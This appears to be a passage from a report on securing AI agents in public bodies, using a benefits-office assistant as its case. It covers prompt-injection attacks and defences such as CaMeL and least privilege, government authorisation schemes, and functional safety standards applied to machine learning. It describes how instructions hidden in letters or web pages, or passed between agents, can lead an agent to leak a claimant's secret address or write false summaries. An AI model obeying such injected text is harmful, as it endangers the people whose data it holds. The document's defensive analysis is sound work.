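The conclusion also depends on the premise that an agent with wide reach could do harm the public body should not accept. This is plainly true of an agent that can read every claimant's file, but not of one that only looks up office opening hours.

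The best evidence against the first premise comes from recent models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. This is a real improvement, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a weakness in about 2% of cases. Attackers also choose their attacks deliberately rather than at random.

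Training a model on more attacks doesn't reliably protect it from prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers in Canada, China and Sweden retrained a small model on successful attacks from two automated tools. The version trained on 7,132 attacks from one tool did worse than the version trained on 4,282 from the other. New attacks hijacked it on up to 47.5% of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 27.5%. The larger set seems to have consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks. The researchers then rewarded variety in the attacks and trained agents to check each action against the user's request. After that, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the difficult tasks.

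The first premise therefore holds in the modest sense that nobody can yet show a given agent to be immune to prompt injection. Schneier considers prevention impossible in the general case, but the argument does not depend on that stronger claim.

Forged letters fool caseworkers too, and nobody asks for proof that a caseworker cannot be deceived. Offices instead limit what a junior caseworker can do alone, partly because of this risk. An AI agent needs at least the same limits, because wording that fools one copy of a model is likely to fool the others.

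The second premise is correct only if "reach" includes more than the agent's list of tools. EchoLeak used an image to send data out. An injected instruction could also make the benefits assistant write a false summary that leads a caseworker to stop a payment the assistant itself cannot stop.

Least privilege, the principle that a user or program gets only the access its task requires, turns the conclusion into a design rule. David C recommends a simple version from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing information from someone has its privileges reduced to that person's. In the case of the woman who fled a violent partner, the assistant would have no access to her new address while it read his letter, so nothing he wrote could make it reveal the address. But the office often cannot be sure who wrote a letter. If it applied the rule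 strictly, the assistant would then have only a stranger's privileges, which are too few for most casework.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is meant to keep an agent useful without letting untrusted text direct it. Suppose a caseworker asks the agent to compare the income in a letter with the income on file and send the result to the claimant's registered address. One language model, the planner, receives this request but not the letter, and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the income figure from the letter.

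Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. It checks these labels against the office's rules before every use of a tool. A hidden request for another claimant's file would reach only the second model, which cannot search for files.

The letter can still supply a false income figure, as any dishonest letter could. It can also affect which of the planner's prepared steps the program takes, for example if the plan treats incomes above a limit differently, but it cannot add a step. The drawback is that the planner must decide what to do without reading the letter, which is awkward when the caseworker's request is "deal with whatever this person wants".

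Studies disagree about how much this drawback affects task success. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated everyday tasks, with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran five models with and without CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which several agents work together. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

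*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks got past CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). In a study by Peters-Gill and colleagues, five models without any defence completed an average of 71% of AgentDojo's tasks. The two studies used different set-ups, so the gap does not show exactly how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL needs a full description of what each tool returns, because the planner writes its program before seeing any results.

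In the researchers' security test, a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, CaMeL cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the gain came from older models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%, so an agency with a strong model would complete fewer tasks with CaMeL and gain little security. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result does not show it is immune, since large tests with adaptive attackers have found weaknesses in every leading model. CaMeL's protection comes from limiting what the planner can see, so it does not depend on whether the model has encountered a similar attack before.

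The remaining attacks exploited handoffs between agents. One agent reads a web page as untrusted data, then includes some of it in a request to a second agent, which treats the request as coming from its user. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents pass instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded, but task success fell by a further 3.2 points on average. A benefits office that protected each of its agents separately would still be vulnerable to these attacks.

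### The allied guidance

In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The agencies, which include the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), CISA and the NCSC, advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), repeats this restriction.

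In one of their scenarios, an organisation lets an agent handle procurement and, to reduce friction, gives it access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks these permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

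Taken literally, the advice would keep agents out of benefits case files, which are sensitive. But the agencies also recommend human approval, and agreement among several agents, for "high stakes actions", which an organisation following the low-risk rule would not assign to an agent. The agencies acknowledge that agents increasingly support mission-critical work, so these controls may be meant for organisations that have gone further than the advice allows.

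Public bodies have reasons to go further. At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, US officials described staff cutbacks and limited contract support (MeriTalk, 2026). Agents could make up for some of this by handling routine work, and claimants would benefit if their payments arrived sooner. The allied agencies accept that agents offer "powerful automation benefits" but do not estimate them. Until standards mature, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

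A benefits office can decide what work to give an agent by considering whether staff could reverse its mistakes. If an agent sends a letter to the wrong team or books a needless appointment, staff can easily correct the mistake. If it changes a claimant's bank details or discloses an address, they may not be able to. The office can therefore let an agent sort letters and book appointments now, provided that this does not require access to the whole case system. The agencies also suggest reducing or dropping low-value processes, which may be less risky than automating them. If claimants have to report the same income on two forms, the office could abolish one form instead of building an agent to read both.

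### Whether a person must approve each step

Officials at the Washington conference disagreed about human oversight. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that the "human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies had the resources to keep a person involved at every step. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring, but said he would not give an agent his own privileges.

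Phogat's position lets a person notice a strange action that no rule covers, and answer for the decision afterwards. But if an agent took ten steps on each of 2,000 letters a day, and a person spent fifteen seconds approving each step, the office would need about eleven full-time staff just for approvals. They would probably stop reading carefully well before the end of the day. On the other hand, the kind of monitoring Rojas favours may reveal a leaked address only after the letter has gone.

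The allied agencies take a position between the two. They want a person to approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, and the system's designers or operators to decide which actions those are. The agent should not decide this itself, because an injected instruction could then make it treat such an action as needing no approval.

Even for these few actions, approval helps only if the person can see what is wrong. The employee in the EchoLeak attack saw an ordinary answer. A caseworker who checks the reply to the former partner can stop the leak only if she knows that the address in it is secret, so the software has to flag it.

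## Security approval of government AI systems

Before a benefits office can switch on its AI assistant, someone has to decide that the remaining security risk is acceptable. In most governments, an accountable official makes this decision, known as a security authorisation, through a set procedure. Staff first classify the data the system will hold, choose security controls (safeguards such as access limits, logs and backups), test them and record the risks that remain. They keep monitoring the system after the official authorises it.

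### The American authorisation to operate

US federal agencies call this approval an authorisation to operate. If the benefits office were a federal agency, its staff would begin by rating the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do as low, moderate or high. Under the federal standard FIPS 199, "high" means severe or catastrophic effects, which include death and life-threatening injury. A wrong income figure might stop a payment, so integrity would be rated moderate. If the assistant broke down for a day, caseworkers would have to read the letters themselves, so availability would be low. If it leaked the new address of the woman who fled a violent partner, she could be killed, so confidentiality would be high. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. This gives the office a practical reason to keep secret addresses out of the assistant's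 reach, because without them the system might need only the moderate set of controls.

The rating determines the starting set of controls, which staff take from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). This catalogue, usually called SP 800-53, covers human error and natural disasters as well as attacks. Staff then adapt the set to the system. For the assistant, the set would include least privilege and a log of every file it opens.

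An assessor checks whether the controls work. To test least privilege, she can use the assistant's account to request a file that account should not be able to access, and the database either returns the file or doesn't. No test for prompt injection gives such a clear result.

For each weakness the assessor found, staff record an owner and a repair date in a plan. The authorising official reads the plan and the test results, and can approve the system, refuse it or approve it with conditions. For instance, she might let an assistant draft replies but not send them. Her approval means that she accepts the risk on the agency's behalf, not that the system is secure. The agency may reopen the decision if the model later changes.

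### Cloud services and FedRAMP

Most agencies rent large language models from cloud providers rather than running them on their own machines. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews such cloud services centrally so that each agency does not have to repeat the work. Under a 2022 law, agencies should lean towards accepting a service that already has a FedRAMP authorisation, though they may still ask for more, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). "We need to trust one another," said federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia, who wants more reuse of authorisations.

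In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) announced that FedRAMP would give priority to conversational AI services for everyday use by federal staff. To qualify, a service had to be in demand within government, be on GSA's purchasing schedule and be able to meet the requirements of a faster pilot process, called 20x, within two months. The 20x process also removes the requirement that a provider find an agency sponsor before starting (GSA, *AI in action*, 2025).

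Even the faster process ran late. FedRAMP put OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise first on its priority list and planned to authorise it for low-impact use by early November. In December, GSA still expected the first three such authorisations in January 2026. FedRAMP also began a second pilot phase, which FedRAMP (2025) called a "massive set of complex changes and requirements", meant partly to simplify reuse. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced a moderate authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface.

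That authorisation covers OpenAI's service but not what an agency builds on top of it, such as the tools that let an assistant search case files. The agency has to authorise those itself. If it has rated its assistant high because of the secret addresses, a moderate authorisation for the underlying model is not enough. The agency should also check that the provider is still in good standing. Since July 2026, FedRAMP has marked certified services that are "In Remediation" and shown which of them have a corrective action plan.

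### GovAssure

The British government launched GovAssure in April 2023 to review the security of the systems that departments depend on most. A department lists its essential services and the systems behind them, then assesses those systems against the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework. An independent reviewer checks the assessment, and the department plans how to fix the weaknesses.

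The framework describes outcomes, such as proper control over who can access a system, and lets the department choose how to achieve them. This suits new technology, because a reviewer can ask how the benefits office limits its assistant's access even if nobody has written a control about AI. But it leaves more to the reviewer's judgement, so two reviewers may disagree about the same assistant.

GovAssure doesn't grant permission to operate. The reviewer reports findings, and the department's leaders remain responsible for the risk. An AI assistant for benefits caseworkers might never get its own review. A reviewer would examine it as part of the benefits system, and only if the department had listed that system as critical. By then, caseworkers might have been using the assistant for some time.

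### From a British code to a European Standard

Neither procedure was designed for language models, and governments have since published additions for AI. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary set of 13 principles for organisations that develop AI systems, operate them or control their data. The table groups the principles by life-cycle stage and gives a benefits office example for each.

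| Stage | Principles | Example for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Give the assistant only the permissions it needs |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | Repeat the evaluations of the supplier's model |
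| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and the people affected | Tell caseworkers how the assistant can fail |
| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | Search the logs for unexpected behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Delete the data and settings on retirement |

Under each principle, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. For example, an operator is required to test a system before deployment but is only advised to use independent testers. The UK government acknowledges in the Code that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after an operator has applied the controls.

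The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) summarises the consultation on the draft Code. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question, 80% supported the plan for a code followed by an international standard. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted mandatory rules immediately. Only 45% of respondents thought the draft was detailed enough. The government called this a majority but still commissioned a guide to putting the Code into practice. It also added the principle on end of life.

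The government then took the Code to ETSI, one of three standards bodies that the European Union officially recognises. In April 2025, ETSI published it as a 15-page technical specification, TS 104 223 (ETSI, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). ETSI then consulted the standards bodies of more than 30 countries to make it a full European Standard (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026). It announced the resulting standard, EN 304 223, on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026). EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists the standard as valid in Estonia from two weeks earlier. The standard keeps the Code's 13 principles and five stages.

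The main gain is greater authority and wider reach, since public bodies across Europe can now refer to the same text. ETSI also expects lower compliance costs for businesses but gives no figures.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

The American additions are at an earlier stage. NIST is writing overlays, which adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to a particular kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists five use cases: generative AI such as the benefits assistant, predictive AI, single agents, teams of agents, and the work of AI developers.

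So far there is only an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) issued in January with 11 sample controls. Six of these are not in the usual set for moderate-impact systems, so agencies would have to do more under the overlay than they do now. NIST left the requirements in all 11 unchanged but added guidance on applying each one to AI and, for vulnerability scanning, a suggestion of when to scan. Under least privilege, for instance, it advises agencies to give the process that trains a model and the service that runs it separate identities, each with access only to the data it needs.

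NIST advises agencies to check a model's input for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This is sensible for a dosing model, which takes in numbers, but it would not suit a language model, because David C's objection to the SQL comparison applies. One of NIST's examples is a model that screens job applicants' CVs, which an agency might well build on a language model.

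The overlays also assume that the system is rated moderate. A benefits office that rated its assistant high would have to start from a stricter set of controls. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption and says it intends to revisit it.

NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists nothing after the January outline. The page was last updated on 20 October. Its new title follows an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans to finalize the whole series in 2027 if resources allow, with the volume on agents last. It derives the overlays from its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, but NIST (2026), a draft successor to that taxonomy released on 9 November, concentrates on agents.

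NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft from December, also applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI for defence. In November 2026, the project's status was still "Reviewing Comments" on its page, now NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. ETSI has already mapped its own requirements to this profile and may have to redo the mapping if the text changes.

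Agencies are free to ignore the overlays. NIST says that organisations may borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" from them as they like.

### Ireland's worked examples

*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, which Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) published in 2026, is the most practical of these documents for a public body. It follows the ETSI standard but reduces its 13 principles to seven and presents them as questions that a small body without AI security specialists can work through. It is advisory, and NCSC-IE states that nothing in it approves a system or accepts its risks.

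In the first of two worked examples, a department lets its staff of about 500 use an AI assistant in a web browser but forbids them to give it case files or personal data. In the second, a department that answers several hundred thousand enquiries a year builds a chatbot that explains entitlements to citizens, along with an internal version for caseworkers. The public version can draw only on material cleared for release. It runs in a separate security zone so that someone who breaks into it cannot reach the internal version from there. Independent testers attack both the model and the computers it runs on, staff test a kill switch for each version, and caseworkers try the internal version before the public one opens.

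Neither example deals with the hardest part of our case, which is that the benefits assistant exists to read live case files. The Irish chatbot has no access to such files. In the first example, staff must also inspect the full contents of a document before uploading it, but this is a weak safeguard because inspection will not show them an instruction in white type. The second example has a better safeguard, software that removes suspicious content from documents before the model reads them.

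### Whether existing practice is enough

Some security specialists see little need for these additions, arguing that existing security practice is enough because AI is software. NIST partly agrees, saying that agencies can manage the risks of AI with methods "similar to those required for any type of software".

Much existing security practice still applies to AI. A database can block the assistant's account from a file just as it blocks a junior clerk's. Logging works too, but the office also has to record which letter the model read, which files it opened, which version of the model was running and what it tried to do. The office can ask an AI supplier, as it would any other, how quickly it patches its software and reports breaches. According to NCSC-IE, many of the measures in its guidance come from existing security frameworks and are not specific to AI.

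Testing carries over less well to language models, because they take open-ended input. If a web form asks for a date of birth, the programmer can make it reject anything that isn't a date, and a tester can check that it does. A tester of the benefits assistant can only try a sample of the letters that claimants might send, because nobody can list them all.

Reviewers also cannot read a language model as they would ordinary software. In such software, a reviewer can find the line that stops a payment when savings exceed the limit and check that the limit is correct. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers and no such line. The UK government recommends that developers make outputs easy for people to assess. Checking outputs can help a caseworker catch a bad letter before it goes out, but it does not reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

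The third difficulty is establishing where the training data came from. An office can trace a software library to its publisher, but even the supplier of a language model may not know who wrote most of its training text. The UK government accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It therefore recommends that they record the web address and date of each item, so that they can later check whether their data included pages known to be poisoned.

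AI is software, so software security applies to it, but it does not follow that software security is enough. When NCSC-IE mapped the ETSI requirements to an existing security framework, it found that such frameworks may need additional controls for AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes a similar warning from NIST that incident-response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

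Defenders of existing practice can reasonably reply that most real breaches exploit ordinary weaknesses. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, stolen passwords and unpatched software were each the entry point in about a fifth of breaches, and phishing ranked third. An office with one security engineer should therefore have her close unused accounts and patch the servers before studying adversarial examples.

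This is a strong argument about what to do first, but a weaker one that nothing more is needed, because the record mostly comes from years when few organisations gave AI agents access to their files. Attackers will target agents once that is easier than stealing a password. The same measures often help against both kinds of attack. For example, an assistant that can open only one claimant's file at a time is less useful both to a thief with a stolen password and to a stranger who hides an instruction to the assistant in a letter.

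### What auditors have found

The defenders also assume that public bodies follow existing practice. In January 2025 the UK's National Audit Office reported in *Government cyber resilience* that the first GovAssure reviews, which covered 58 critical systems, had found several basic controls at a low level of maturity. These included keeping track of equipment and software, monitoring for attacks and planning how to respond to them. The results are worrying because departments had chosen these systems for their importance, but that also means the results don't show how the average government system would do.

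The auditors also counted at least 228 legacy systems, which are outdated and hard to maintain or protect. They found that the government did not know how vulnerable these systems were to attack. About half had no fully funded repair plan. One in three cyber security posts in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff.

In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* that an estimated 28% of central government systems counted as legacy in 2024, and that about a third of the 72 highest-risk ones still lacked money for repair. AI would depend on data that was hard to get out of such systems, and the committee was concerned partly about the quality of that data.

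Old systems can also undermine the controls that an AI agent needs. Suppose the benefits office keeps its case files in a 1990s database with one shared account for all connected software. The office then can't limit the assistant to one claimant's file without building something between the assistant and the database. Without monitoring, the office won't notice if the assistant opens 500 files overnight. An authorising official who approves the assistant based on the supplier's documents would miss most of the risk.

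### Evidence from suppliers

The official still needs those documents, because most of what a benefits office knows about its model comes from the supplier. NCSC-IE advises public bodies to ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components and their versions. When somebody announces a flaw in a software library, the office can check the list to see whether its assistant uses that library. For AI, suppliers can extend the list to include the model's origin, the sources of its training data and the versions of its datasets.

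An accurate bill of materials can still fail to reveal a security problem. A supplier may truthfully list "public web pages" as a source without knowing that 250 of them contain a backdoor. Cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, have a similar limit. The UK Code requires developers to publish hashes for any model components they hand over. The office can then confirm that nobody altered a file in transit, but not that the file was safe to begin with. If the office uses the model over the internet, as most do, it never receives the file and cannot check it against a hash.

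Hosting location is easier to find out. It affects which country's authorities can demand the data and whether the office can meet its own data protection duties. But an attacker can make an assistant leak a file from a server in Dublin as easily as from one in Virginia. The office also has to know what the supplier does with the letters it receives. In the first Irish example, the department opts out of having its content used for training, then checks every month that no update has reset the option.

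Certificates such as ISO 27001 and audit reports such as SOC 2 describe how a supplier manages its own security. They help an office judge whether an intruder could steal case data from the supplier's computers, but provide almost no evidence about whether the model will follow an instruction in a letter. For that, the office needs the results of adversarial tests and the conditions under which the tests were run. The UK government recommends, but does not require, that developers share these results and their system documentation. It does require operators to repeat evaluations on any model they intend to use, which would be a lot of work for a small council.

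Hosting an open-source model, as in the second Irish example, gives a department more control over its data and lets it test the exact model it will run. But the department has to do its own patching and monitoring, and it may know no more about the training data than a customer of a commercial service would.

Operators who follow the Code may use a poorly documented model if they justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to compensate. The Code gives the example of an operator who had no other supplier available. Since few companies make the most capable models, many offices could give this reason. The authorising official can still refuse, or approve the assistant only for letters that contain nothing sensitive.

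## Functional safety and why machine learning fits it poorly

An official who authorises a system's security accepts the remaining risk of attack. A waterworks also has to show that its protective equipment will stop a chlorine overdose, whatever the cause. Engineers usually do this with IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), the general functional safety standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. Related standards cover particular industries, such as IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for cars. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that engineers follow IEC 61508 worldwide, although it is not a harmonised European standard.

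### From a hazard to an integrity level

The standard takes engineers from a hazard to a piece of equipment in five steps:

1. Identify the hazards and the events that could lead to them. At the waterworks, the main hazard is too much chlorine entering the supply.
2. Decide how often the resulting harm would be tolerable. Suppose the answer is one poisoning in 10,000 years.
3. Remove as much of the hazard as possible by design, for example with a smaller pump, and assign safety functions to deal with the rest. One such function is a trip, which shuts the chlorine valve when a sensor reads above a limit.
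4. Work out how rarely each safety function may fail. This gives its safety integrity level (SIL).
5. Build the function with the methods that the standard prescribes for that level.

The second step takes the most judgement, because somebody has to decide how many poisonings a town should tolerate. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) points out that the failure rates are numbers, but choosing a level is much harder to quantify, and industries do it differently. Car makers, for instance, grade each hazard by how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it.

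The fourth step uses these bands:

| Level | Chance of failing on a demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an event that the safety function must handle. The middle column applies to functions that face at most one demand a year, like the chlorine trip. The right-hand column applies to functions that face more than one a year or work continuously, like railway signalling. At SIL 4, such a function may fail dangerously no more than once in about 11,000 years.

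A higher level means that the danger without the function is greater, so the function has to fail less often. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* misleadingly says that it means a "greater … risk of failure".

### The chlorine trip

Suppose that operators at the waterworks set the target dose by hand, and that about once in twenty years (0.05 times a year) one of them sets a target that would poison people. An alarm prompts a colleague to step in, but this fails one time in ten. The trip is the last protection. The expected number of poisonings a year is

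demands per year × chance that the alarm fails × chance that the trip fails.

To keep this at or below 0.0001, the trip may fail on at most

0.0001 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.02,

or 2% of demands. That is in the band for SIL 1.

Now the waterworks lets the dosing model set the target. The model does better than the operators on ordinary days but misjudges unusual water, and about once in two years it asks for a dangerous dose. Demands rise to 0.5 a year, and the limit becomes

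0.0001 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.002,

or 0.2%, which requires SIL 2. Nobody has altered the trip, but it may no longer be good enough. AI outside a safety function can thus change what the safety function has to achieve.

The waterworks can partly fix this by testing the valve more often. If a valve sticks λ times a year and engineers discover this only at tests T years apart, the average chance that it is stuck when needed is roughly λT/2. With yearly tests, a valve that sticks once in 25 years has the 2% chance allowed at first. To reach 0.2%, engineers would have to test it about every five weeks. But more frequent valve tests do not reduce errors in the trip's software, for which SIL 2 also calls for stricter development methods.

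The multiplication also assumes that the alarm and the trip fail independently of whatever caused the overdose. If the dosing model and the alarm use the same chlorine sensor, a falsely low reading can cause an overdose and also stop the alarm from sounding. If every overdose happened this way, the alarm would provide no protection, and the trip would have to fail on no more than 0.02% of demands, which requires SIL 3. A trip that used the same sensor would not prevent these overdoses either.

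The waterworks has to count the demands an AI controller adds, but IEC 61508 limits the credit it gets for those the controller is supposed to prevent. Unless the controller was developed as a safety-related system, the operator may not claim fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year. For an ordinary controller, the operator therefore could not rely on a supplier's claim that its model would cause a dangerous dose only once in 200 years. At that rate, the trip could fail on 20% of demands and would need no SIL.

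### Why an error rate is different from a failure rate

This arithmetic suits valves, which wear out at rates engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, but if a programmer enters the trip's limit in the wrong unit, the trip may fail on every demand until somebody corrects the program. This is a systematic failure. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors can eliminate such a failure.

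IEC 61508 therefore treats the two kinds of failure differently. For random hardware failures, engineers calculate a rate and compare it with the band. For software, they follow methods such as structured design, independent review and tests that run every branch of the program, with stricter requirements at each level. Experts matched these methods to the bands by judgement, and nobody has confirmed by measurement that software written with SIL 2 methods fails on fewer than 1% of demands.

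A trained model's errors are systematic failures, even though they can be expressed as a rate, like the random failures of a valve. A model that sets a wrong dose on 1% of days will set the same wrong dose whenever the same readings recur, and its errors may cluster in a drought. A second copy of the model would make the same errors at the same moments, whereas a second valve would probably not stick on the same day as the first. The standard's remedy for systematic failures is its list of software methods.

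### Where machine learning breaks the standard's assumptions

These methods assume that developers write down what the software should do before they build it. For the trip, they can write "close the valve if chlorine exceeds the limit for ten seconds". For the ambulance-ranking model, they can write "put critically ill patients first", but they cannot list every way a frightened caller might describe a heart attack, so they supply past calls instead. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, describe the same problem with recognising pedestrians. A set of training examples is necessarily incomplete, so nobody can trace each hazard to a requirement and each requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it. The paper suggests partial specifications where possible. For example, developers can specify that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall and discard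 any detection that breaks the rule.

Reviewers are also supposed to read the design but, as in a security review, they cannot read a trained model. Safety engineers normally give each hazard its own safeguard and keep the safeguards separate so that they can check them one at a time. A trained model does not keep them separate, so if developers add drought records to stop summer overdoses, the winter doses may change too. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, conclude that developers have to validate the whole system again after any retraining.

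Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. At the higher safety integrity levels, IEC 61508 calls for tests that execute every statement and branch of a program, because an untested branch may contain an error. A typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a test with a single water sample can reach 100% coverage without showing how the model behaves in a flood.

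Training data determines a model's behaviour less predictably than source code determines a program's. Salay and colleagues point out that training twice on the same data can produce two different models. A safety assessment of the first model may not hold for the second, even if both score equally well on the test set.

### What the standard's tables say

The software part of IEC 61508 contains tables that rate techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL). AI appears in one entry, as a technique for correcting faults. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) reports that this technique is "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1. From SIL 2 upwards, the table marks it as not recommended, but a developer may still use it by justifying it to the assessor. Becker and colleagues also note that another part of the standard describes AI as a very efficient way to predict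 and correct faults.

The entry covers only AI that repairs faults in a running system, and does not rate neural networks that set a chlorine dose or control when a valve trips. It is under review for a future edition.

Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software components and found that about 40% did not apply to machine learning. A rule against using one variable name for two purposes, for instance, has no counterpart in a neural network. Black-box tests, which check only inputs and outputs, applied unchanged. But most of the highly recommended techniques that did apply belonged to the lower integrity levels, where the risk is smallest.

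ISO/IEC's later review of the tables in IEC 61508, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), marks most techniques as applicable to AI. It disagrees with the earlier review less than this suggests, because it covers everything needed to run a model, including ordinary code such as mathematical libraries. It calls coding standards "very difficult" to apply to the model itself and says that formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI system.

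### ISO/IEC TR 5469

That document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is the main international attempt to connect AI with functional safety. Its drafters worked with the team that maintains IEC 61508, according to *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022). As a technical report, TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements.

The report sorts uses of AI by their effect on a safety function. The table gives its usage levels with examples from the waterworks.

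| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system; automatic decisions possible | A model decides when to shut the chlorine valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system; no automatic decisions | A model warns that the trip's valve is wearing out |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A coding assistant drafts the trip's software |
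| B2 | Helps to develop a function that cannot | A coding assistant drafts software that only reports valve wear |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | The dosing model |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model forecasts the electricity bill on a separate computer |

The dosing model belongs at level C because ISO/IEC list AI that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system as an example of that level.

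A separate three-class scale describes how well engineers know how to check the technology. They can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no such methods are known. A dosing model with five coefficients that a chemist has checked could be Class I, while a deep neural network would more likely be Class II or III. One product can contain components of different classes, since the libraries that run a neural network may be Class I even if the network is not.

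The two scales together determine what is required. At level D, existing ways of reducing risk are enough for any class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. At levels A1 to C, Class II technology must meet extra requirements, and ISO/IEC know of no adequate methods for Class III. At these levels, the scheme also allows only models that stop learning before they go into service. A dosing model that retrained itself every night on the plant's readings would not qualify for level C, however accurate it was.

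Whether a system belongs at level C or D can be disputed. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. Its designers put it at level D because a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it. That seems too lenient, because if the model wrongly shows a room as clear, an operator may wait instead of closing a valve, and the shutdown then has to act when it otherwise would not. ISO/IEC's own example places a system with this effect at level C.

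The ambulance-ranking model is harder to classify. If the control room counts as a safety-related system, the model resembles A2, since a dispatcher makes the decision. But if dispatchers simply work down the list, the ranking is in effect the decision, as at A1. The model cannot be at level D, because an ambulance control room has no equivalent of an emergency shutdown to protect the heart-attack patient ranked ninth. The benefits assistant falls outside the scheme because there is no safety function for it to affect.

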